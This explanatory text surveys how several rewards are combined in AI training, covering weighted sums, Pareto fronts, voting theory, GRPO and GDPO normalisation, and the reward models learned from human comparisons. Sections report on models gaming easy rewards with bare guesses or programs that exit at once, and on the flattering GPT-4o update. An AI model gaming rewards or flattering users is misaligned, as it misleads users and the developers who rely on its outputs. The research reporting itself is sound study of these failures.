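In a weighted sum, a weight sets how much of one quantity the agent will trade for another. The robot's original weights made avoiding one collision worth 100 minutes. If an engineer switches the clock from minutes to seconds and leaves the weights alone, avoiding a collision becomes worth only 100 seconds. The robot then takes plan B, the riskiest route, even though the hospital's priorities haven't changed.

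Designers often remove units by rescaling each measure so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The rescaled scores still imply a rate of exchange between the measures, but it is harder to see. The table shows the scores with time and safety weighted equally, first for the three original routes and then with a fourth added.

| Plan | Minutes | Chance of collision | Score without D | Score with D |
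|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 7 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| D | 30 | 0 | – | 0.5 |

Nobody would choose D, which is as safe as A and takes three times as long. But adding it makes the range of times 25 minutes instead of 5, so avoiding a collision becomes worth 500 minutes instead of 100, and the robot switches from C to A. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, list calibrating scales as an unsolved problem for agents with several objectives, and think some choice of relative scale is unavoidable.

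Some of the weights come from market prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a transport system that must limit both travel times and pollution. If the operator must buy pollution credits, their price sets the weight on pollution, and the weight changes whenever the price does. A beautiful view that a new train line would block is harder to price. An economist could measure how far nearby house prices fall, but the survey points out that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives.

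A designer can therefore infer the weights from people's choices. Suppose the hospital's managers judge that, of the three original routes, A is better than B and C is better than A. The first judgement requires a collision penalty above 100 and the second requires one below 150, so any penalty between those values fits both. More comparisons would narrow the range. If no weights fit, either the managers' judgements are inconsistent or a weighted sum is the wrong rule.

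### Options that no weights select

Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two measures, where higher is better. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weighting selects (4, 4), even though neither of the other options is better on both measures. If the measures are medicines and meals delivered to a ward, (4, 4) is the only option that delivers both. A rule that scores each option by the lower of its two measures gives 0, 0 and 4, so it selects (4, 4).

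All three options are on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without losing on another. On a graph, choosing by a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler towards the options from the top right and taking whichever it touches first. The weights set the ruler's angle. The point (4, 4) lies below the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so at any angle the ruler touches one of those two points first. An option at (6, 6) would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

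Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave a geometrical argument that weighted sums reach every part of a front only if it has no dents (called concave regions by researchers who maximise rewards). The front of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test game, is dented almost everywhere. A submarine can collect a treasure worth 1 after one move, one worth 124 after 19 moves, or one of eight in between, such as 74 after 17 moves. Every weighting of treasure against time gives the highest score to either the nearest or the farthest. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared algorithms in environments with discrete actions and concluded that scalarisation functions often fail to approximate the front accurately.

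Das and Dennis explained that even on a front without dents, evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced options, because each weight corresponds to a slope of the front. Suppose a robot that delivers x meals in a shift has time for 100 − x²/100 medicines. Setting the weight on meals to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 leads to about 6, 21, 50, 100 and 100 meals. A designer who tried only these five weights would not find a plan with 75 meals.

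Weighted sums are easier to defend if the agent can randomise. Tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives an average of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both measures. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), if policies can be random, trying every weighting finds all the weakly Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those that no other policy beats on every measure. If policies must be deterministic, the method can miss some. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: the average discounted returns that an agent can achieve with policies based only on the current state form a convex shape, which has no dents.

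This reply works when only averages matter. But a patient who gets no meal today is hungry even if the ward's weekly average is fine. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) concludes that concave regions are worth finding when the user has a non-linear utility, wants a deterministic policy and cares about the result of each run. A weighted sum also can't pick out the best mixture of routes B and C from the earlier example, because every mixture scores 5 at w = 0.5.

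Rules that can select an option in a dent have drawbacks too. Judging each option by its lower score ignores the other score, so (4, 4) ties with (4, 9) and beats (3.9, 100). It also compares raw numbers, so a change of units can change the choice. Multiplying the two scores gives the three options 0, 0 and 16. Rescaling a measure doesn't change this ranking, because it multiplies every product by the same amount, but moving a measure's zero can. Adding 10 to every option's first score changes the products to 0, 100 and 56, so (4, 4) no longer wins.

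Smith and colleagues favour a conservative rule that transforms each measure before adding them together, so that losses count for much more than gains. With the formula 1 − e⁻ˣ, for example, a gain of 2 adds 0.86 to the score and a loss of 2 subtracts 6.39. They report that an agent using this type of rule solved a small test problem faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before pursuing its task. However, an agent with many objectives and a very conservative rule might never act. A reader of their essay commented that the result is still a single objective, only with a more complicated formula.

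### Averaging before or after combining

A non-linear rule can give different scores depending on whether the agent averages before or after applying it, as in the earlier example of the ward that needs both medicines and meals. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order can reverse a choice. Its example uses the rule u = x₁² + x₂² and two gambles. Gamble L₁ gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chances. Gamble L₂ gives (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) one time in ten.

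| Gamble | Average outcome | Rule applied to the average | Average of the rule's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| L₂ | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

An agent that averages first chooses L₁, while one that applies the rule first chooses L₂, because the rare 10 becomes 100 when squared. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that the two orders always agree for a weighted sum. A designer who switches to another rule therefore also has to decide which step comes first.

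Hayes and colleagues suggest averaging outcomes before applying the scoring rule when people care about the total over many runs, and applying the rule first when each run matters by itself. Their example is a power plant with a limit on pollution. Suppose its emissions alternate between 60 and 130 tonnes a day, an average of 95. The plant complies with a yearly average limit of 100 tonnes a day, but if it is fined for each day above 100, it pays every second day. A patient choosing a treatment gets only one outcome, so the rule should be applied to each possible outcome before averaging. Most researchers who study agents with several objectives nevertheless average first.

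One reason is that applying the rule first makes learning harder. As with the square-root utility described earlier, the agent has to consider what it has already collected, and Roijers and colleagues warn that adding this history to the state can make the problem too large to solve.

### Combining the aims of several people

The numbers to combine may also represent different people's interests. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under two assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The first is that each person's ranking of gambles, and the group's, meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The second is that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Skalse and Abate proved a theorem of similar form about combining rewards.

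Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so someone still has to compare different people's gains. Multiplying all of a visitor's utilities by ten leaves the visitor's preferences unchanged but makes the visitor count ten times as much in the sum. Switching from minutes to seconds made time count for more in a similar way.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring that the group's ranking satisfy independence. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just choosing one of them, but a weighted sum of their utilities gives the coin toss the same score as giving the kidney to either patient. Harsanyi replied that groups are not exempt from the rules of rational choice.

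The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. They both want the duel only because they disagree about who will win, so their shared preference is a poor reason for the group to approve of it.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, covers rules that use only people's rankings, with no information about how strongly they prefer one option to another. With at least three options and a finite group of people, no rule can meet all these conditions:

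- it produces a complete and transitive group ranking from any set of individual rankings
- it ranks X above Y whenever everyone does
- its ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two
- no single person's strict preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose a nurse ranks three routes A, B, C, a patient ranks them B, C, A, and a visitor ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Awarding points avoids such cycles but lets a third option affect how the group ranks the other two. Suppose first place earns 2 points and second place earns 1, and three people rank the routes A, B, C while two rank them B, C, A. B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two people who favour B move C to last place, A beats B by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Plan D had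 a similar effect on the robot's choice between A and C.

Despite Arrow's result, majority voting gives a consistent ranking if all the options lie on a line, such as room temperatures, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with utilities does not remove the impossibility unless the rule can also compare utilities between people. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the impossibility because it concerns one fixed set of preferences and allows different weights for another set. The same problem arises when a score is learned from many people's comparisons, often without any record of who disagreed with whom.

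### Normalising rewards for language models

Developers who train language models often reward several things at once, such as a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. The software adds up each answer's rewards and calculates

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

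Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) showed that this calculation discards information even after the rewards are summed. Take a group of two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071. Subtracting the mean from each total and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. When the other answer earns neither reward, an answer that earns both therefore gets no stronger signal than an answer that earns one.

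Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. When the second answer earns one reward and the first earns none, the advantages are still −0.7071 for the first and 0.7071 for the second. When the second earns both rewards, they are −1.4142 and 1.4142. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow as developers add more rewards.

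Some differences between answers still disappear. Suppose three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO can distinguish, but with equal weights it gives no signal either. Each reward is 1 minus the other, so their normalised values cancel exactly.

Normalising each score separately also changes how much each concern counts from one question to the next. Suppose the designer gives correctness and brevity equal weights, and four of eight answers to a question are correct while seven are short enough. Being correct raises an answer's normalised score by 1.87 and being short enough raises it by 2.83, so brevity counts for about one and a half times as much as correctness.

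GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the paper's tests. With GDPO, a small model trained to use software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the totals (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the model trained that way never learned the required format. In the mathematics tests, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

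| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, because brevity was much easier to learn than mathematics. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, but only combining this with GDPO raised accuracy above its starting point.

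Other developers soon adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train a system that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information.

### When the easier reward takes over

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies how an easy reward can displace the one that matters most. It defines multi-reward hacking as a failure in which the combined reward favours a policy that is worse by the true objective. This can happen even if every reward measures something worthwhile.

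Li and colleagues considered a language model that chooses between aiming for a correct answer and aiming for a short one. Suppose aiming for a short answer always produces one, which is correct 10% of the time. Aiming for a correct answer succeeds 91% of the time, and the answer is short 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity each earn a reward of 1, aiming for brevity earns 1.1 on average and aiming for correctness earns 1.01. Li and colleagues proved that in this situation the average GRPO update eventually makes the model always aim for brevity, even if it starts out favouring correctness. The proof covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, never lowers the total when an answer earns another reward, and gives more for one reward than for none.

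They then trained models from the Qwen family on mathematics problems with two additional rewards, one for answers shorter than 200 tokens and one for negative final answers. The second was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. The table shows the proportion of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts. Before training, this proportion was 0.14 for the smaller model and 0.08 for the larger one.

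| Reward used in training | Brief, 1.7B model | Brief, 4B model | Negative, 1.7B model | Negative, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Equal sum | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 other | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Lower of the two | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Each normalised separately | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Other reward only if correct | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

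When trained on the equal sum, both models learned to answer the brevity test with a bare guess of about nine tokens. In programming tests with a reward for speed, models learned to write programs that exited immediately. The lower-score rule, which selected the balanced option earlier, also did badly in most of these tests. It gives no reward for a long correct answer, so a model can get more reward from short guesses that are occasionally right. The separately normalised rewards came from MO-GRPO, which works like GDPO but omits the final rescaling across the batch.

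Giving a concern a small weight often fails to limit its influence because of the normalisation. On a hard question where every answer is wrong, a brief answer may get 0.1 and a long one 0. In a group of two, GRPO turns these totals into 0.7071 and −0.7071, as it would if brevity had a weight of 1. Li and colleagues varied the weight on negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5 with the smaller model. A lower weight delayed the collapse, but at every weight the model ended up giving negative answers almost every time.

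The last row of the table shows their remedy, which scores an answer as

R = P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ),

where P is 1 if the answer is correct, A is 1 if it earns the other reward, and λ sets how much the other reward adds. With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct one gets 0.5, and one that is correct and brief gets 1. This is half the total that Liu and colleagues used when they gave the length reward only to correct answers, so two groups arrived at essentially the same rule. In the brevity test it made answers 33% to 44% shorter than training on correctness alone, at a cost of 3 to 5 percentage points in problems solved.

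The rule requires one reward to take priority. To choose it, Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model's output least, because they expect a reward with an easy shortcut to change it a lot. In every test, this was the correctness reward. They acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee a good reward, and that their method does not handle several equally important goals.

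These experiments used additional rewards that the researchers made easy to earn, and the theorem covers a single choice with two yes-or-no rewards. Liu and colleagues found milder damage. After about 400 steps of GRPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model began to give fewer correct answers, which they call a partial collapse. It still solved 23.1% of the AIME problems, down from 29.8% before training. With GDPO, the model kept improving. Their 4,000-token limit probably left enough room to solve many problems, whereas 200 tokens often does not.

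### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began to reverse the update on 28 April because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the rewards interacted. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward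 signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An added signal can have this effect even if nobody lowers the weight on the old one. Suppose a candid answer scores 6 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 7. The candid answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but the flattering one wins by 12 to 11 when training adds the two scores.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings, so the case is weaker evidence about cause than the controlled experiments. But it shows how such a problem can get through testing. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically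 measured flattery, and it began adding ones that do after withdrawing the update.

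## Learning a score from human judgements, and testing it

The new signal in OpenAI's update came from users who rated one answer at a time. Developers more often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, because most people find this easier than scoring each answer consistently. Developers can then use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge a new answer as a single number.

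### From comparisons to scores

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, divides the work into three stages. A language model writes candidate answers, people or other models judge them, and developers turn the judgements into a training signal. For pairs of answers, the last stage usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

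P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Here r is an answer's score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance.

Before training, the scores are arbitrary. After each comparison, the training procedure raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite result. Suppose nine people in ten choose A. When A's score leads B's by ln 9 (about 2.2), the logarithm of the odds, the model assigns A a 90% chance of winning. Each vote for A then raises the lead by 0.1 of a unit, and each vote for B lowers it by 0.9. Nine votes for A cancel one vote for B, so the lead settles there.

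These scores have no fixed zero. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every score changes none of the predictions. If people only compare answers to the same question, the constant can differ between questions, so a poem with a score of 3 may be as good as a recipe with a score of 7.

Developers then train the language model to write answers y with high scores r(y), usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing y, and let β be the strength of the penalty. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues explain in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that the best policy writes y with a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

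Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method from 2023, turns this result around. It defines an answer's score as

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π is the language model in training, and puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then adjusts π until the formula fits the comparisons as well as it can. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still assumes that one score per answer explains people's choices.

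With either method, a small β makes the best policy almost always write the answer that the majority prefers. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and nine people in ten prefer A. With β = 1, the best policy writes A nine times as often as B. With β = 0.1, it writes A 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times as often.

### What a majority vote leaves out

A's lead of 2.2 reflects how consistently people choose A, not how much they gain from it. Suppose each of the nine gains 1 from A and the tenth person loses 20. The average effect is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so A is worse on average even though it has the higher score. If the tenth person lost only 0.5, the average effect would be +0.85, but the votes would be the same, so nobody could distinguish the two cases from the votes alone.

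Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model does not receive, such as who made the judgement, what instructions they had and what mood they were in. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

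Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats another one. This matches the points-based voting described earlier. The proof uses the fact that the best fit predicts the right total number of wins for each answer. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more wins.

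The Borda count can give the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which careful thought would show that A is worth 2, B 1 and C 0, but evaluators have little time and notice some differences more easily than others. In one version, 60% of them prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so B gets the highest score.

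Ordinary preference learning does better when hidden context acts like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the noise has the same distribution for every answer, and is not too unusual, the scores rank answers by their average utility. They also proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Because the result is a vote, people may gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants A to win could vote for C over B, even though they think B is better than C, because B is A's closest rival.

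Shirali and colleagues show that DPO also ranks answers by Borda count. In one of their examples, three equal-sized groups of users judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

DPO favours the medium summary, which no group likes much. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the groups' numbers can be compared with each other. Someone who wants to avoid upsetting anyone might also choose it.

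The ranking depends on which other answers people happened to see, which is harder to defend. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data. They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated a reward for each of the four replies in three political groups. The Borda count ranked first a reply that was only the second or third choice of each group. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared put a different one first.

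### Recording the disagreement

A distributional preference model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. One learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts that A beats B with probability Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents differences in how people judge an answer, so it can stay wide no matter how much data developers collect.

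They tested these models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The models trained on the combined data were given no label showing which criterion applied to each comparison. The researchers then gave each model pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They also measured how often each model's choice of the more helpful answer to a harmless question matched people's choice.

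| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

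The cautious versions rank each answer by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below, so an answer that some people find very helpful and others find harmful gets a low rank. Learning the distributions reduced the preference for harmful answers only when they were used in this cautious way.

The models also showed that the combined data mixed two criteria. In the version with a mean and a spread, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. However, the experiment tested only how reward models rank prepared answers, and did not use them to train a chatbot. The model trained only on harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer much less often than any cautious model did, which suggests that it is better, where possible, to record which criterion each judgement used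 than to infer it later.

A mean and a spread can still fail to show how people disagree. If half of them score an answer 1 and half score it 5, a bell curve fitted to those scores peaks near 3, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated judgements of the same answer often form clusters or split into opposing groups. Its models can learn distributions with several peaks, and they produced such distributions more often where people disagreed more strongly.

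Comparisons alone also leave the scale of the spread uncertain. Doubling every μ and every s leaves Φ's input unchanged, so a large gap with strong disagreement can produce the same comparison results as a small gap with little disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds separate anchor data to the comparisons.

Other methods try to identify different groups of people. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues infer a user's type and adjust the reward to suit it. This is much harder with anonymous votes, because a 50% split could come from two opposed groups or from people who are all indifferent. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue that developers need judgements of three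 answers at a time to separate such groups.

One person can also find two answers impossible to rank, like the two job offers described earlier. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that developers commonly discard such cases as errors. They propose letting people choose from four replies: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they cannot be compared. Their model learns a list of scores for each option and predicts "cannot be compared" when each option is much better on a different measure. This keeps information about where aims conflict, but it makes training harder. They prove that any model with the properties they want has a non-convex training loss, so a standard training procedure may settle on a poor fit.

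All these methods assume that people have preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this assumption, because people may form a weak preference only when asked, or pick an answer without having a preference. A more detailed model of such judgements would preserve meaningless details.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the reward model gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even chance for every pair, even though 70% of people agreed on each one.

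Scores can fail to fit the votes even when preferences don't form a circle. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A scores 2 points higher than C, so 88% of people should prefer A to C. If only 73% do, no three scores match all the votes. Xing's exact condition for a perfect fit is that the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons.

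Xing checked this condition using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The main analysis covered 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the total variation in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5% from random noise alone. Chance would produce a figure this high less than 1% of the time, though the evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The best scores still predicted the votes almost as well as possible, losing only about 0.003 bits of information per vote, so a single score loses very little when ranking whole models. The votes covered many different questions, so they don't show how often people's preferences form a cycle on any one of them.

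An easier test for a reward model is whether, in every pair of answers, it gives the higher score to the one most people prefer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that scores which pass this test exist exactly when no majorities form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They also show that if three or more people each rank a set of answers at random, with a fixed probability for each choice, the chance of at least one circle quickly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, and it becomes unlikely that any answer beats all the others. Both of these results depend on the rankings being random. Real people agree about many pairs, such as a correct sum and a wrong one, so circles matter more for questions of taste or opinion.

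Circles can arise because people attend to different features in different comparisons, or because a group contains several rankings that are each consistent but conflict with one another, as with the three people who voted on routes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes circles in language models' choices to the second cause. Developers often use such models as judges in place of people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more circles with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge than with the stronger GPT-4-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo, circles were generally more common when the models being compared were close in quality.

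The General Preference Model can represent a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each answer is a direction on a clock face, and A's advantage over B is the sine of the angle from A to B. Answers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time, but no fourth direction beats all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer lists can represent an answer that beats every member of some cycles, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle for which they cannot.

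To remedy this, Huang and colleagues add an ordinary score to the circular part, so that a clearly better answer can beat everything in the circle with a high score. The combined model did better than either part alone on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, but the example they highlight is a gain of only 1.23% with a small language model.

The language model also needs a way to learn from preferences that give no answer the highest score. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed, makes training a game between two models. Each is trained to write answers that people would prefer to the other's. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Liu and colleagues show that if one answer beats every other, the solution is to give that answer every time. The method can preserve some variety,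 but a majority still decides each comparison, and a large loss to a few people counts no more than a small one.

### Testing a learned score

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training data, and count how often it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Because people don't always agree, even a perfect model can't match every choice. If 70% of people prefer answer A, it will match only 70% of their choices. The labels can also be doubtful. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate reward model to check several popular datasets and found a considerable number of pairs in which the rejected answer got the higher score. In such cases, either the person or the reward model could be wrong.

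A good fit can also come from how developers collected the data. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly if the chosen answers come from one source and the rejected answers come independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of its probability under the first source divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a developer pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's and labels the strong model's as better. If the strong model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and their answers don't differ otherwise, an answer with bullet points scores 4.4 higher than one without. The reward model has learned to recognise the strong model's formatting, and it will do well on test pairs made the same way.

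A reward model's high accuracy matters less if the language model later writes answers that were rare in the test. Suppose 1% of test pairs contain a confident fabrication, and the reward model always scores it higher than the other answer but ranks every other pair correctly. Its accuracy is 99%, but a language model that maximises its score will fabricate every answer. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error above zero, some realistic data allow a bad policy to result, and keeping the language model close to its starting point doesn't always prevent this.

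Noam Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a language model very slowly if the answers the language model currently writes all get nearly the same score. A reward model that scores a bad answer 0.50 and a good one 0.51 ranks them correctly but provides little signal. A less accurate reward model with larger gaps may produce better results sooner. How much the scores vary depends on which answers the language model writes, so the same reward model can suit one language model and not another. GRPO's normalisation helps when the gaps are small, but not when the scores are identical.

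Researchers have built harder public benchmarks as they noticed such problems. RewardBench (2024) tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. RM-Bench (2024) pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varies their style. When the wrong answer had the more polished style, leading reward models chose correctly only 46.6% of the time on average, worse than guessing. RewardBench 2 (2025) includes one good answer and three bad ones for most questions, and reward models initially scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

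The Ties section of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should give the correct answers similar scores and rank them all above the wrong ones. Ties therefore also tests whether the gaps between scores are a sensible size, while accuracy on pairs measures only whether the better answer scores higher.

Equal scores are a problem when the answers differ in quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score. A developer can test for this by breaking one step of a correct proof, keeping its length and style the same, and comparing the scores of the two versions. If the scores are equal, training a language model on them won't favour the valid proof.

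The test needs an expert who knows which step is wrong. Ordinary evaluators may be evenly divided between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because the important difference is hard to notice. Xing shows that their votes cannot distinguish these explanations, but that their response times might help. In an experiment with 25 people and 31,854 trials, participants chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging an argument, so it remains to be tested whether response times would help with answers from a language model.

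### Measuring the distance between reward functions

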